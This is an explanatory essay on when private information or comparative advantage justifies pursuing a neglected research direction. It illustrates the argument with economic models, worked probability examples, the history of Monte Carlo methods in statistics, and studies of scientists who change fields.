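# Private information and comparative advantage as reasons to pursue a research direction nobody is working on

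## Why an efficient field can leave a direction open to one group

An unworked direction is a line of research that almost nobody in a field is pursuing. Every science has many, and most deserve neglect because the question is dull, no available method can answer it, or someone tried, failed and never wrote up the failure. A researcher who finds one that looks promising has to explain why the many capable people searching the field for good problems didn't choose it.

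A researcher is sometimes right to pursue a direction that nobody else in the field is working on. The usual justification is an edge, meaning any skill, data, access or background that makes the direction worth more to its holder than to others in the field. A group may have measurements that nobody else has, or come from a discipline whose methods the field never learned. The same argument applies in statistics, coding theory and AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Most of the argument comes from economics, where people have long debated when a single trader can know better than a market.

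### Efficient relative to whom

Economists call a market efficient when prices already reflect the available information, so nobody relying on that information can expect to beat the market. Efficient prices can still turn out to be badly wrong. Suppose a share has a 40% chance of rising by $5, a 20% chance of falling by $10, and a 40% chance of not moving. The expected change is zero, so an ordinary buyer gains nothing on average. An executive who has read the company's unpublished accounts and knows that the rise is coming also knows that the price is too low, so the market is efficient relative to the ordinary buyer but not relative to the executive.

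Holden Karnofsky carried the idea over to philanthropy in GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency* (2013), a post for the charity evaluator he helped to start. He treats efficiency as a matter of degree: the harder and more intelligently people search for good opportunities, the more talent and dedication it takes to find one they missed. If philanthropy were extremely efficient, he reasons, his organisation might lean heavily on its own staff's interests and experience when deciding where to look, since those would be the areas where it had the best chance of outdoing everyone else. (His own view put philanthropy somewhere in the middle.)

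In an efficient field, members have already taken up the directions worth pursuing given what they know and can do, so a direction may still be open to a group that knows or can do something the others can't. The forum writer johnswentworth states the general rule that easy routes to a lot of money or status don't stay open, and gives being the best in the world at a relevant skill as one way around it. Having an unusual combination of skills is another. In research, the reward is a publishable result, which is no longer available once somebody publishes it. If an idea is fairly obvious and the tools for it have existed for at least three years, somebody has probably done it under another name, tried it and got nothing, or judged the answer not worth a paper.

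Even in an efficient field, a good direction is more likely to be open in three circumstances. First, the tools it needs may be only months old. When Google released the language model BERT in 2018, researchers rushed to apply it to every standard problem in language processing, and by the middle of 2019 the straightforward applications had been done. Everyone gets a new tool at the same time, so speed matters more than any particular background. Second, the work may need data or resources that others cannot get, and the direction can stay open for as long as one group keeps them to itself. Third, the work may need a combination of insights that few people have had reason to acquire. Physicists invented Markov chain Monte Carlo, a way of computing with complicated probability distributions by random sampling, in the early 1950s, but Bayesian statisticians, who badly needed such a method,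 took it up only around 1990. Before then, hardly anyone knew both what the method could do and where the statisticians' calculations got stuck.

Fields can also overlook directions that are valuable by their own standards. Robert Gallager published a family of error-correcting codes in 1963. For years afterwards, students read in textbooks that practical codes were unlikely ever to come close to the theoretical limit on reliable communication. In 1996 David MacKay and Radford Neal showed that a slight variation on Gallager's codes came very close to that limit, so the necessary ideas had been in print for three decades. Such cases are a reason to be cautious about presuming that a field is efficient, but they are a biased sample, because people rarely tell stories about directions that were rightly ignored.

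### Two different grounds

People who defend an unusual choice of direction tend to conflate two claims that need different support. The first is that they have private information, which is evidence about the direction's promise that the rest of the field lacks. This claim implies that the field's judgment is incomplete and that colleagues would revise it if they saw the evidence. The second is that they have a comparative advantage, which means they can do this kind of work while giving up less other work than someone else would. Someone who makes only this second claim can agree with the field that the direction is a poor choice for most people in it.

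One way to distinguish private information from comparative advantage is to ask what would happen if the group published everything it knows. If colleagues would drop their own work and join in, the group was relying on private information, and publishing ends its advantage. If they would read the paper with interest but return to their own work, and the group would still be right to continue, it is relying on comparative advantage, which publishing leaves intact. A claim to private information fails when the evidence is weaker than the group thinks, whereas a claim to comparative advantage can fail because the group has misjudged other people, about whom it may know very little. A single asset can provide both advantages. For example, staff at a hospital with twenty years of unusual patient records may have noticed a pattern that nobody else has seen, and they can also do the follow-up study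 at a fraction of the cost.

### What neglect does to the estimate

Without private information, a researcher should expect an unworked direction to be worse than average, because others have tended to pass over the bad ones. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 20% of directions are good enough to repay the effort, and that the field leaves 10% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones unworked. Out of 1,000 directions, 20 good ones and 720 bad ones would remain. A researcher who knew only that a direction was unworked would then put its chance of being good at 20 in 740, or 2.7%, down from 20% before checking who was working on it. Economists call this effect adverse selection.

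Suppose the researcher has private evidence from a small experiment that comes out positive for 60% of good directions and 3% of bad ones. A positive result is then 20 times as likely for a good direction as for a bad one, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Among the 740 unworked directions, the experiment would come out positive for 12 good ones and about 22 bad ones, so a positive result raises the chance that the researcher's direction is good to 36%. If the researcher has misjudged how often bad directions produce positive results, and the true rate is 15%, the likelihood ratio is only 4. The experiment would then come out positive for 108 bad directions along with the 12 good ones, and the chance would be only 10%.

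In odds, with L for the likelihood ratio of the private evidence, the calculation is short:

odds that the direction is good = (0.20 / 0.80) × (0.10 / 0.90) × L = L / 36

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 only brings the estimated chance of success back to 20%, where it stood before the researcher accounted for the field's neglect. Raising it to 50% takes a ratio of 36. If a success would be worth five times what the project costs, the project needs a 20% chance to break even, so a researcher who believes the ratio is 20 goes ahead, while one who has correctly measured it as 4 stays out. The decision therefore depends on the false-positive rate, which researchers seldom measure and have good reason to imagine is low.

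The evidence also has to be new. If the promising pattern is visible in graphs the field published years ago, other people have seen it and not pursued it. The 10% and 90% already include their reaction, so multiplying by L again would count the same observation twice.

An edge can also help without supplying any evidence that the direction is good. Suppose the direction requires a dataset that the researcher has and hardly anyone else does. Good directions of this sort will stay unworked nearly as often as bad ones, say 85% of the time against 90%. Of the 1,000 directions, the field then leaves 170 good ones and 720 bad ones unworked, so the chance that an unworked one is good is 19%, barely below the original 20%. Because few others could have pursued the direction, the fact that nobody has is only weak evidence that it is bad. Any private evidence the researcher has is therefore added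 to a much higher starting probability than if the dataset were widely available.

| | No private evidence | Likelihood ratio 4 | Likelihood ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect unexplained | 2.7% | 10% | 36% |
| Neglect explained by the missing dataset | 19% | 49% | 83% |

Modest evidence with a good explanation for the neglect (49%) beats strong evidence with no explanation (36%). Someone with a hunch about a direction nobody is working on may therefore gain more from finding out why it is neglected than from gathering more evidence for the hunch.

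The explanation has to be true, and convenient explanations are easy to find. A researcher who is only 50% sure that the missing dataset explains the neglect should put the chance at about 12%, not 19%. The researcher can usually check the explanation. If three other groups have comparable data and none has pursued the direction, lack of data was not the obstacle.

A direction that seems neglected may already have funders, so the neglect is worth checking. In 2012 GiveWell became interested in meta-research, the study and improvement of research practice, and could not identify any major foundation working on it. When it looked more closely, it found several interested funders, and others that paid for such projects as part of their support for a particular field. It also found that people were already spending tens of millions of dollars on asteroid impacts, a cause that sounds far-fetched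 enough to be ignored. Finding that others are working on a direction makes it look more promising, because they chose it too, but leaves a newcomer with less to add.

### Other people's choices as evidence

A theorem about traders in *Information, trade and common knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) gives an extreme answer to the question of how far a researcher should defer to what others do. The paper starts with a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season and must decide whether to speculate on it. The theorem assumes that earlier trading has left no exchange that would benefit everyone, and that traders are averse to risk and agree on how to interpret any given piece of news. It also assumes that when a deal is proposed, its acceptability to all parties is common knowledge: each knows it, each knows that the others know it, and so on.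 Under these conditions, private information produces no trade. Nobody still needs to trade for insurance, so the only remaining motive is to win a bet, and the other side's willingness to take the bet is evidence that one's own side would lose it.

In their numerical example, two traders consider a one-dollar bet on whether a hidden state is 1 or 2. Each trader has imprecise information about a signal that takes one of five values. When the value is 3, the trader who would bet on state 1 knows only that it is 3 or 4, and so gives state 1 a two-thirds chance. The other trader knows only that it is 2 or 3, and so gives state 2 a two-thirds chance. Judging by these odds alone, both traders should bet.

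But each trader can work out when the other would refuse. At value 1, state 1 is four times as likely as state 2, and the opponent, who can recognise that value, would stay out. So if the trader backing state 1 knows only that the value is 1 or 2, and the opponent is willing to bet, the value must be 2, where state 2 is three times as likely as state 1. The trader should therefore refuse in that case. By the same reasoning, the opponent should refuse when they know only that the value is 4 or 5. Both would accept only at value 3, where the two states are equally likely, and a trader with even a slight dislike of risk would decline that bet too. Both traders have real information, but it gives neither an edge once they take the other's behaviour into account.

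A researcher can reason this way without the theorem by asking what colleagues would have done if the direction were good, given what they could see. A well-informed supervisor who is delighted to give a topic away is doing something close to taking the other side of a bet on it. Milgrom and Stokey also prove that, once markets reopen, the change in prices "swamps" each trader's own signal, so the trader could forget the signal and lose nothing. If activity in a research field were as informative as those price changes, nobody in the field could have a useful private view.

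The result depends heavily on the endless chain of mutual knowledge. In the same example, traders who think just one step ahead about each other still make the bet. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) criticises the assumption of rational expectations from which the chain comes. Milgrom and Stokey themselves close by asking why traders would gather information if they cannot profit from it, and how prices could come to reflect information on which nobody acts.

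Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), had built a model around that puzzle. A risky asset pays a return u = θ + ε. Any trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, and nobody can learn ε. Those who do not pay see only the price. When informed traders learn that θ is high they bid the price up, which passes some of their knowledge on to the rest, but the supply of the asset also fluctuates at random, so the uninformed can never be sure why the price moved. As more traders pay, the price becomes more informative and the benefit of paying shrinks, until the informed and the uninformed do equally well. In the case that Grossman and Stiglitz solve in full, with some traders informed and others not, this balance requires

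Var(u | price) / Var(u | θ) = e^(2ac)

where a measures traders' aversion to risk. The left-hand side compares how uncertain the return remains for somebody who knows only the price with how uncertain it remains for somebody who has paid. The gap closes when information is free and widens as information becomes dearer. A price that revealed everything could not last, because every informed trader would stop paying and read the price instead. Once they had all stopped, the price would reveal nothing and it would pay somebody to start again. Grossman and Stiglitz call the resting point between these extremes an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

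For research, this means that the effort needed to evaluate directions limits how efficient a field can be. Its members will have already examined the directions whose promise anyone can judge after an afternoon's reading. A direction that takes two years in another discipline to evaluate can stay open, and the longer the evaluation takes, the more open the direction can remain. By the same reasoning, an insight that took only a weekend to reach deserves suspicion, since anyone else could have reached it as quickly.

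In the model's equilibrium, informed traders do no better than the others after paying c, so someone who buys information to gain an edge should expect, on average, only to recover its cost. The gain goes to people who already have the knowledge for some other reason, such as a physicist who moves into a field that turns out to need physics. In practice, searching for an edge can even leave investors worse off. Mitchell Petersen, who explains the Grossman–Stiglitz point in plain language in Kellogg Insight's *The Groucho Marx Theory of Efficient Markets* (2019), quotes an estimate by the economist Kenneth French that the typical investor would have earned 0.67 percentage points more a year between 1980 and 2006 by giving up the search for bargains and holding the whole market.

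A research field differs from a market in several ways. It has no prices, only a count of the people working on each direction, and an outsider cannot tell from a count of zero whether people tried and failed or never looked. A sceptic about a fashionable topic can stay away but cannot profit from its decline as a short seller could, so crowded directions may stay overrated for years. A good unworked direction needs only one group to take it up, so the presumption that an unworked direction is poor holds up better than the presumption that a crowded one is good, though only if that group can find funding and a journal. Researchers also compete for publications and posts, and a field can be very efficient at producing citations while it neglects work that would matter more. People disagree, too, about what is valuable. In a comment on GiveWell's post, Brian Tomasik argued that charity has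 no common unit of good and that somebody with unusual values should find it less efficient. Karnofsky replied that finding oneself alone for that reason is also some reason to doubt the values. The most fundamental difference is that the value of a research direction depends on who does the work, whereas a share pays the same to any owner.

### Who should take the neglected direction

Comparative advantage rests entirely on that dependence. Econlib, an online economics library, says that a person has a comparative advantage in producing something if they can produce it at lower cost than anyone else, and warns that this is different from being the best at it. We can illustrate this with two researchers, Ana and Ben, by scoring a year of their work in arbitrary units of value.

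| | Popular direction | Neglected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 |
| Ben | 6 | 6 |

Ana is better than Ben at both kinds of work, so she has the absolute advantage in both. But if each direction gets one of them, Ben should take the neglected one. The total is 16 with Ana on the popular direction and Ben on the neglected one, and 14 the other way round. Ana gives up 1.25 units in the popular direction for every unit she produces in the neglected one, while Ben gives up only 1. *Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade* presents comparative advantage as a principle of optimisation, which fits this case well because Ana and Ben exchange nothing and the only question is how to get the most from the two of them.

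Comparative advantage can settle who should take the neglected direction if someone must, but not whether anyone should. In the example, the total is again 16 if both Ana and Ben take the popular direction. Now suppose the neglected direction turns out to be worth half what they hoped, so that Ana would yield 4 there and Ben 3. Ben is still the right one to send, because he gives up 2 units on the popular direction for each unit he gains on the neglected one, while Ana gives up 2.5. Any discount that applies equally to both leaves this comparison unchanged. But sending Ben gives a total of 13, and keeping both on the popular direction gives 16.

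Crowding is the usual reason to send someone to a neglected direction. Suppose the second person on the popular direction contributes half of what they would alone, because the best problems have been taken. Ben then adds 3 there, for a total of 13, and sending him to the neglected direction brings the total back to 16. The choice depends on private information as well as comparative advantage. Suppose Ben would produce 6 if the neglected direction is good and nothing if it is bad. He then needs better than an even chance that it is good to beat the 3 he can have for certain. The researcher with strong private evidence but no explanation for the neglect has a 36% chance, which is too low. With the dataset as well, the chance is 83%, which easily justifies the move.

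*Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, research notes from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a similar example with two people. Carlie would produce 2 units in research and 7 in outreach, and Dave would produce 1 and 4. If there is no crowding, both should do outreach, for a total of 11. If each role has room for only one person, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, for a total of 8 rather than the 6 they would produce the other way round. This holds even though Dave is worse at research than Carlie and better at outreach than at research.

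The notes add the condition that people must respond to one another's choices, which matters a good deal for unworked directions. If Dave will do outreach whatever happens, Carlie adds nothing by joining him and should do research, even though the ideal arrangement is the reverse. Markets produce this response through prices, but a research field mostly lacks it, and one person's decision to enter an empty direction will rarely cause anyone else to move. So it makes sense to compare what that person would add in each place if everyone else stayed where they are.

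Crowding does not always reduce returns, either. In an appendix, 80,000 Hours considers a case of increasing returns, where value grows with the square of the effort in each activity and Dave's outreach score drops to 3. The two people then produce a total of 100 if both do outreach, against 50 if they split up. Research can also have increasing returns in its early stages, when each newcomer brings tools that others can reuse and is able to check their results. A group working alone lacks these benefits, so Ben's 6 may be too high for his first year and too low for his fifth, if others have joined him by then.

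The harder problem is knowing the numbers. West (2022), in *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, describes job candidates who think they should stay and look after their employer's obscure database because they know it better than anyone else in the world. This reasoning ignores demand, since the world may have more use for them as middling designers somewhere else. West adds that people outside a hiring process rarely know who else is available, and concludes that the theory misleads people more often than it helps them. 80,000 Hours is more hopeful, but advises people to start from what they would achieve without coordination and to adjust only as far as the evidence about others allows. There is very little such evidence for a direction nobody is working on. Ben can look up what Ana has published on the popular direction, but nobody has seen her attempt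 the neglected one, so her 8 is his guess.

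## Knowing two fields at once

A researcher with no special data can still have an edge if few other people know the same two subjects. John Wentworth's *Being the (Pareto) Best in the World* (2019) makes this argument. Hardly anyone can become the world's leading expert on proteomics (the large-scale study of proteins) or on macroeconomic modelling. It is much easier to become good enough at the two that nobody else is better at both. If there are problems that call for applying macroeconomic models to protein data, that person is the best qualified in the world to work on some of them.

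Such a person is on the Pareto frontier of skills, meaning that nobody else matches or beats them on every skill in a given combination. Barring ties, only one person can be the best at a single skill, but many people can be on a frontier for two skills, each a little better than their neighbour at one and a little worse at the other.

### How many combinations there are

If frontiers are so rewarding, people should have crowded onto them already. Wentworth replies that there are too many frontiers for that. With 100 specialties, he counts 10,000 pairs, a million triples and something like 10^30 combinations of all sizes. His figures for pairs and triples are too high, because multiplying 100 by 100 counts statistics with gerontology and gerontology with statistics as two different pairs, and also pairs every specialty with itself. The correct numbers are:

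pairs = (100 × 99) / 2 = 4,950

triples = (100 × 99 × 98) / (3 × 2) = 161,700

The figure of 10^30 is about right, since 100 specialties have 2^100 possible combinations. But nearly all of those contain dozens of specialties, far more than anybody learns.

The correction matters most for pairs. Suppose a science has 100 specialties and 10,000 researchers, each of whom knows three specialties picked at random. Each researcher covers three pairs, so an average of about six people know both specialties in a pair, and only about a dozen of the 4,950 pairs have nobody. But about 94% of the possible triples have nobody. Someone who knows two specialties in this science is therefore usually not the only one who knows both, while someone who knows three is usually the only one with that combination.

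Researchers tend to learn second fields that are close to their first. Many statisticians know some epidemiology, but hardly any know condensed-matter physics. Pairs of neighbouring fields are therefore more crowded than the average suggests, and the empty pairs tend to be fields that are far apart, where there may also be less to find.

### Rivals and useful problems

Wentworth gives two limits to his argument. One is how close the nearest rivals are, which he calls elbow room. Suppose we score skill in statistics and in gerontology, the study of ageing, from 0 to 100, and each problem requires a minimum score in both. A researcher with 70 in each can handle any problem that needs no more than 70 in either. One rival has 72 in statistics and 68 in gerontology, and another has the reverse. All three are on the frontier, but only the researcher can handle problems that need more than 68 in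 both. Those problems fill a 2-by-2 corner of the 70-by-70 square of problems the researcher can handle, less than 0.1% of its area. If the rivals had 90 in one subject and 40 in the other, the corner would be 30 by 30, or 18% of the square.

The other limit is that this area may not contain any useful problems. Being the best table-tennis player among sprinters, for example, opens up very little. Wentworth thought in 2019 that the combination of cryptography and monetary economics was especially rich. A rare combination of skills, like a dataset that nobody else has, can explain why nobody is working on a direction, but it does not make the direction good.

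Rivals with scores of 90 and 40 could also cover the whole square by writing a paper together, and Wentworth remarks that academics easily find fruitful problems by working with another department. But someone first has to notice that statisticians know how to solve the gerontologist's problem. A gerontologist who has never heard of the solution won't go looking for a statistician, so a person who knows some of both subjects has an advantage in spotting the problem, even if a team would be better at solving it.

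A 2024 reply on the same forum is more pessimistic about combining skills. It supposes that everyone has 100 points to divide among their skills, and that reaching a professional standard in a field takes about 50. Nobody can then have 60 points in both architecture and teaching, so a problem that needs both stays unsolved, even if many people would benefit from a solution. This scarcity protects people with the right combination of skills from competition, but everyone else loses by it. The reply concedes that the model is wrong, since some people are better at most things than others, but the shortage doesn't depend on the exact numbers. One remedy it proposes is to accept an amateur's level in the second subject. A brilliant architect with 10 points in teaching may be among the best people available for a problem that needs both. On this view, many neglected problems need only a beginner's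 knowledge of several subjects, so anyone who has that knowledge can attempt them with little effort.

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), Wentworth turned the argument into advice for newcomers to alignment. He quotes a warning from Adam Shimi, who later ran an incubator for unusual alignment research, that most people who look for a direction nobody has tried end up in the most obvious one, which everybody has tried. Wentworth recommends starting from knowledge that others in the field lack. He says he gained a lot of insight into agency from systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. Singular learning theory similarly applies algebraic geometry to neural networks. If a new idea needs only programming and some machine learning, which most people in alignment know, he advises writing it up but not being surprised if somebody has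 already done it.

Wentworth adds that it is a very promising sign if existing alignment work seems obviously wrong to a newcomer in a way that a typical reader of the forum would miss. This is weak evidence by itself, because an overconfident newcomer has the same experience. It counts for more if the newcomer can point to a result in the other subject that the existing work contradicts. Some people in alignment also doubt that technical breadth is what the field most lacks, and put more weight on a willingness to stay confused for years without publishable results. If they are right, knowing a second subject is worth less than Wentworth supposes.

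### How a method from physics reached statistics

Statisticians took almost forty years to adopt Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method from physics. It is a good case for testing the argument because several of the people involved have written about why it took so long.

Bayesian statisticians describe what they don't know with a probability distribution, which they revise into a "posterior" distribution when data come in. The posterior contains the answer to any question about the unknown quantities, but computing an answer means averaging over all the values those quantities could take. A computer can approximate the average by trying ten values of each unknown, but that takes a million combinations for six unknowns and 10^20 for twenty. In the mid-1980s, leading Bayesians reported that their best integration methods worked for up to six unknowns.

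Physicists at Los Alamos had faced a similar obstacle in the early 1950s. They wanted the average properties of a large collection of particles, taken over every possible arrangement, where an arrangement with energy E has weight exp(−E/kT). Here T is the temperature and k is a physical constant. Almost all arrangements picked at random have negligible weight, so random picking wastes nearly all the effort. In 1953 Nicholas Metropolis and his colleagues published a way round this, which starts from one arrangement and wanders:

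1. Move one particle a small random distance.
2. Calculate the change in energy, ΔE.
3. Accept the move with probability min(1, exp(−ΔE/kT)). Otherwise put the particle back and count the old arrangement again.
4. Repeat many times, and average over the arrangements visited.

In the long run, the walk spends time in each arrangement in proportion to its weight, so a plain average gives the right answer. The first published runs used 16 warm-up rounds followed by 48 to 64 more, and took four to five hours on the Los Alamos computer (Robert and Casella, 2008, *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo*).

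The same procedure works in statistics if the posterior probability replaces the physical weight. Each step of the walk considers a new set of values for the unknowns. If the new values are more probable than the current ones, the walk always moves to them, and if they are a third as probable, it moves to them one time in three. Since only the ratio matters, any constant that multiplies both probabilities cancels out. The constant in a posterior is one of the integrals statisticians couldn't calculate, and with this method they no longer need it. To see this, somebody had to know both that the physicists' method needs only ratios and that statisticians were stuck on the constant.

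Radford Neal, who researches these methods at the University of Toronto, thinks there was no other obstacle. In an online comment, he said that the methods of the 1950s could have been applied immediately to many Bayesian problems. Robert and Casella suggest other reasons: computers were too slow, and statisticians lacked training in Markov chains (random processes in which each step depends only on the current position) and doubted that the method was practical.

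Tanner and Wong (2010), in *From EM to Data Augmentation*, reject the first two of these. By 1987 university departments had workstations that staff could run overnight at essentially no charge, and statistics students had been taking courses that covered Markov chains since the mid-1970s. They think statisticians' problems differed from physicists'. A physicist's particles are all alike and obey the same law, whereas a statistical model contains unknowns of different kinds, and its probabilities can be too hard to compute even as a ratio. Statisticians first needed a trick from their own subject, adding extra unknowns that make the problem easier. If some patients' measurements are missing, for example, the computer can fill them in at random using the current estimate of the model, then draw a new estimate as if the data were complete, and repeat both steps. A 1977 paper had made filling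 in missing data a standard way of finding a single best estimate. In 1987 Tanner and Wong used it to sample from the whole posterior.

Tanner and Wong are assessing their own contribution, so a reader may want to discount their account a little. But the record of the 1980s makes it hard to believe that statisticians had never come across the method. In June 1987, at a large international meeting of Bayesian statisticians, Stuart Geman explained how to use it to sample from a posterior. Tanner and Wong found no sign in the published discussion that anyone saw a use for it outside image analysis, and Geman called such techniques research tools and poor substitutes for purpose-built algorithms. A well-known 1964 textbook had put the method in its chapter on statistical mechanics instead of the one on general principles. In 1970 W. K. Hastings published a more general version in *Biometrika*,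 a leading statistics journal. Hastings knew the physicists' work and wrote for statisticians, but his examples were standard distributions and random matrices, and nobody tried the method on a Bayesian problem until the 1980s.

Statisticians changed their minds quickly after 1990, when Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith combined the extra unknowns with a version of the method that Geman and his brother had used on images, which redraws one unknown at a time while holding the rest fixed. They applied the result to models that every statistician recognised. Robert and Casella were in the audience in Quebec in June 1989 when Smith first presented the general method, and still remember their shock. They also credit a run of papers showing that the method was easy to use, and BUGS, a software package that appeared as early as 1991.

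The opportunity lasted 37 years, from 1953 to 1990, if Neal is right, or about a decade if Tanner and Wong are right that the last missing piece arrived around 1977. Either way, knowing the physics was not enough, since Hastings knew it and stopped short. The people who succeeded also knew in detail which calculations working statisticians were unable to do.

### The method that waited for its software

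The original algorithm moves by random walk, which takes roughly 10,000 steps to get 100 step-lengths from its starting point because it keeps doubling back. Four physicists published Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in 1987 for simulating quarks and gluons. It avoids most of the doubling back by giving the walk momentum.

Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, explains it with a frictionless puck sliding over a surface of hills and valleys. The puck's position stands for the values of the unknowns, and the surface is low where those values are probable. The computer gives the puck a push in a random direction, follows it for a while and proposes the place it has reached as the next sample. With position q, momentum p, mass m and height U, the equations for one unknown are:

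U(q) = −log(posterior density at q)

H(q, p) = U(q) + p² / 2m

dq/dt = p/m and dp/dt = −dU/dq

The total energy H stays constant as the puck slides. If the computer followed the motion exactly, the method could accept every proposal, however far away it was. But the computer has to simulate the motion in small steps, which introduces errors, so the method accepts a proposal with probability min(1, exp(−ΔH)), where ΔH is the error in the energy.

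How the computer calculates those jumps matters a great deal. Neal tests this on the simplest valley, U = q²/2, where a graph of momentum against position should trace a circle. The obvious method, with steps of 0.3, produces a path that keeps spiralling outwards. A scheme called leapfrog updates the momentum by half a step, then the position by a full step, then the momentum by another half. With the same step size, its path looks the same as the true circle. Leapfrog adds hardly any work, but someone who had never simulated moving bodies would have had little reason to know about it.

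Neal began using the method in 1992, as a doctoral student of Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network researcher who had used Markov chain Monte Carlo in the early 1980s. Neal was applying Bayesian statistics to neural networks, which have many unknowns that depend on one another in complicated ways, so a slow random walk does badly on them. The method also needs the slope of the surface, dU/dq. This is laborious to work out for many statistical models, but neural network researchers already computed it routinely to train their networks. By Neal's account, the method was often hundreds or thousands of times faster than simpler ones. He gave talks on it, made it a major theme of his thesis and, in 1993, wrote a review of the physicists' methods that statisticians could follow.

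In a chapter written in 2010 and published in 2011, Neal could point to only a handful of other statistical applications of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and he called the method under-appreciated. It spread quickly after that. Stan, a widely used package for Bayesian statistics, relies on the method, and its manual cites Neal's chapter. The University of Helsinki's course text *Chapter 13 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC)* describes samplers based on the method as the most efficient general-purpose ones.

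Nobody seems to have established why the later review succeeded when the 1993 one had not, and Neal says he doesn't know. The most plausible explanation is that the method took a lot of work to use until Stan came out in 2012. Before then, anyone who wanted to use it on a new model usually had to derive the slopes by hand, write the program and find a good step size by trial and error. Stan does all of this automatically. Two decades earlier, BUGS had done something similar for the simpler methods, which also caught on at about the time software made them easy to use. If this is right, Neal's chapter mattered because it reached people who were ready to build the method into a package.

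Neal concludes from this history that research communities are very far from efficient, and he blames incentives that reward minor variations on familiar methods over learning unfamiliar ones. Another explanation is that the field did well with what its members knew, and Neal had an edge because he knew more. Until 1970 the method was in physics journals, which statisticians can hardly be blamed for not reading. But from 1970 it was in one of their own leading journals, and from 1993 they had a review of the newer methods written for them. A field that promptly took up whatever its members could learn would have responded sooner, so Neal's verdict is mostly right for those years, though the labour of using the method excuses some of the delay.

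A researcher choosing a project in 1992 faced a different question, and the idea of an edge is more helpful in answering it. Neal had already learned the physics, so he could use it with little extra effort. He also published everything he knew, yet most colleagues went on with their own work for nearly two decades. Because his advantage lasted after publication, it was mainly comparative advantage rather than private information. The slow uptake that Neal complains of protected his lead, but it also meant that he waited eighteen years for most statisticians to use what he had shown them.

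### Outsiders in contests and in careers

This success story, like others, is weak evidence about how often such attempts fail. Data on large numbers of outsiders are a better guide to the odds, but the best-known studies seem at first to contradict each other.

In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied contests on InnoCentive, an online marketplace where companies offered prizes for solutions to scientific problems from their laboratories. Anybody could enter, and the judges did not know who had written each entry. Across 166 problems and more than 12,000 scientists, solvers were more likely to win the further the problem was from their own field. They solved roughly three in ten of the problems, many of which the companies' own scientists had failed to solve.

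*The pivot penalty in research* (Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues, 2025) measures how the impact of scientists' work changes when they move to new topics. It compares the journals a new paper cites with those its authors had cited before, and treats a small overlap as a large pivot. Across millions of papers and patents, impact fell steeply as the pivot grew. About 7% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with about 2% of the papers furthest from it. The penalty has grown over five decades. It also appears when outside events such as the COVID-19 pandemic prompted people to move, which makes it harder to attribute to weaker researchers pivoting more.

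In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous referee of an earlier version of the paper praises the data but thinks the benefits of pivoting deserve more attention, and suggests that the rewards may come later. That is plausible for work like Neal's, which most of its eventual users ignored for eighteen years. The referee also brings up changes in what journals prefer, and questions measuring distance by journals instead of fields.

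Prejudice among reviewers is probably only a small part of the explanation. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (2025) finds that journals and reviewers don't consistently reward or punish work that crosses disciplines. The effects are modest, and their direction depends on whether the topic or the background knowledge crosses disciplines and on how well the two fit together.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that people who applied to doctoral programmes outside their earlier discipline were less likely to be admitted. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to write exceptionally successful papers, which is evidence against the view that pivots fail more often but produce more of the rare great successes. If admissions committees had merely been prejudiced, they would have held pivoters to a higher standard, and those admitted should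 have done better than their classmates. They did worse, which suggests that the committees had noticed a real disadvantage, although academics in the same discipline also decide who graduates, so prejudice could have affected that result too.

The penalty varies, however. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) tracks machine learning researchers through the rise of deep learning, when staying put became the worse choice. Researchers who kept to their older methods gradually lost impact over the decade. But those who moved were joining what was becoming the busiest part of their field, so their success is weak evidence of how someone would fare in an empty one.

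The contest results and the pivot penalty can both be true because the studies count different attempts. A scientist who reads a contest problem and sees no way to solve it doesn't enter, and so never appears in the contest results.

| | Read it | Submit an answer | Have a correct answer | Success per submission | Success per reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 100 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 5% |
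| Outsiders | 1,000 | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0.4% |

Half the insiders submit a solution, since the problem is in their field and they all have some idea about it. Outsiders submit only if they recognise the problem as one their own subject can solve. Outsiders who submit are therefore twice as likely to be right as insiders who submit, even though insiders who read the problem are more than twelve times as likely to solve it as outsiders who read it. The companies' own scientists have also often tried the insiders' methods already, so those methods fail on a disproportionate share of the problems that reach a contest.

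The 980 outsiders who gave up lost perhaps an hour each. A scientist who changes field may spend two years learning the new one before discovering whether the old one is useful there. If it isn't, the weak papers from those years count in the data on pivots. Some people also change field for reasons unrelated to any particular problem, such as a job offer or new funding, and they are more like the outsiders who only read the problem than the ones who sent in an answer.

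If success returns five times the investment, as in the earlier example, an outsider with a 20% chance of success breaks even on average, while one with a 0.4% chance loses almost the whole investment. So it makes sense to find a specific problem before moving into the other field. A researcher can look for one with little effort by reading the field's lists of open problems or sitting in on its seminars.

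Using a method from another field may not require moving into that field. The pivot penalty applies to people whose new papers cite unfamiliar journals, and a statistician who borrows one method from physics will still cite mostly statistics. Neal was already working on Bayesian neural networks when he took up the physicists' method, so he didn't have to win acceptance in a new community or learn which problems it cared about. For people who do have to change fields, support from someone in the new field seems to help. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* reports that the admissions penalty for changing disciplines was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone who had published in the target discipline. The evidence is only suggestive, and strong applicants may find it easier to get such a letter.

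## Algebraic geometry applied to neural networks

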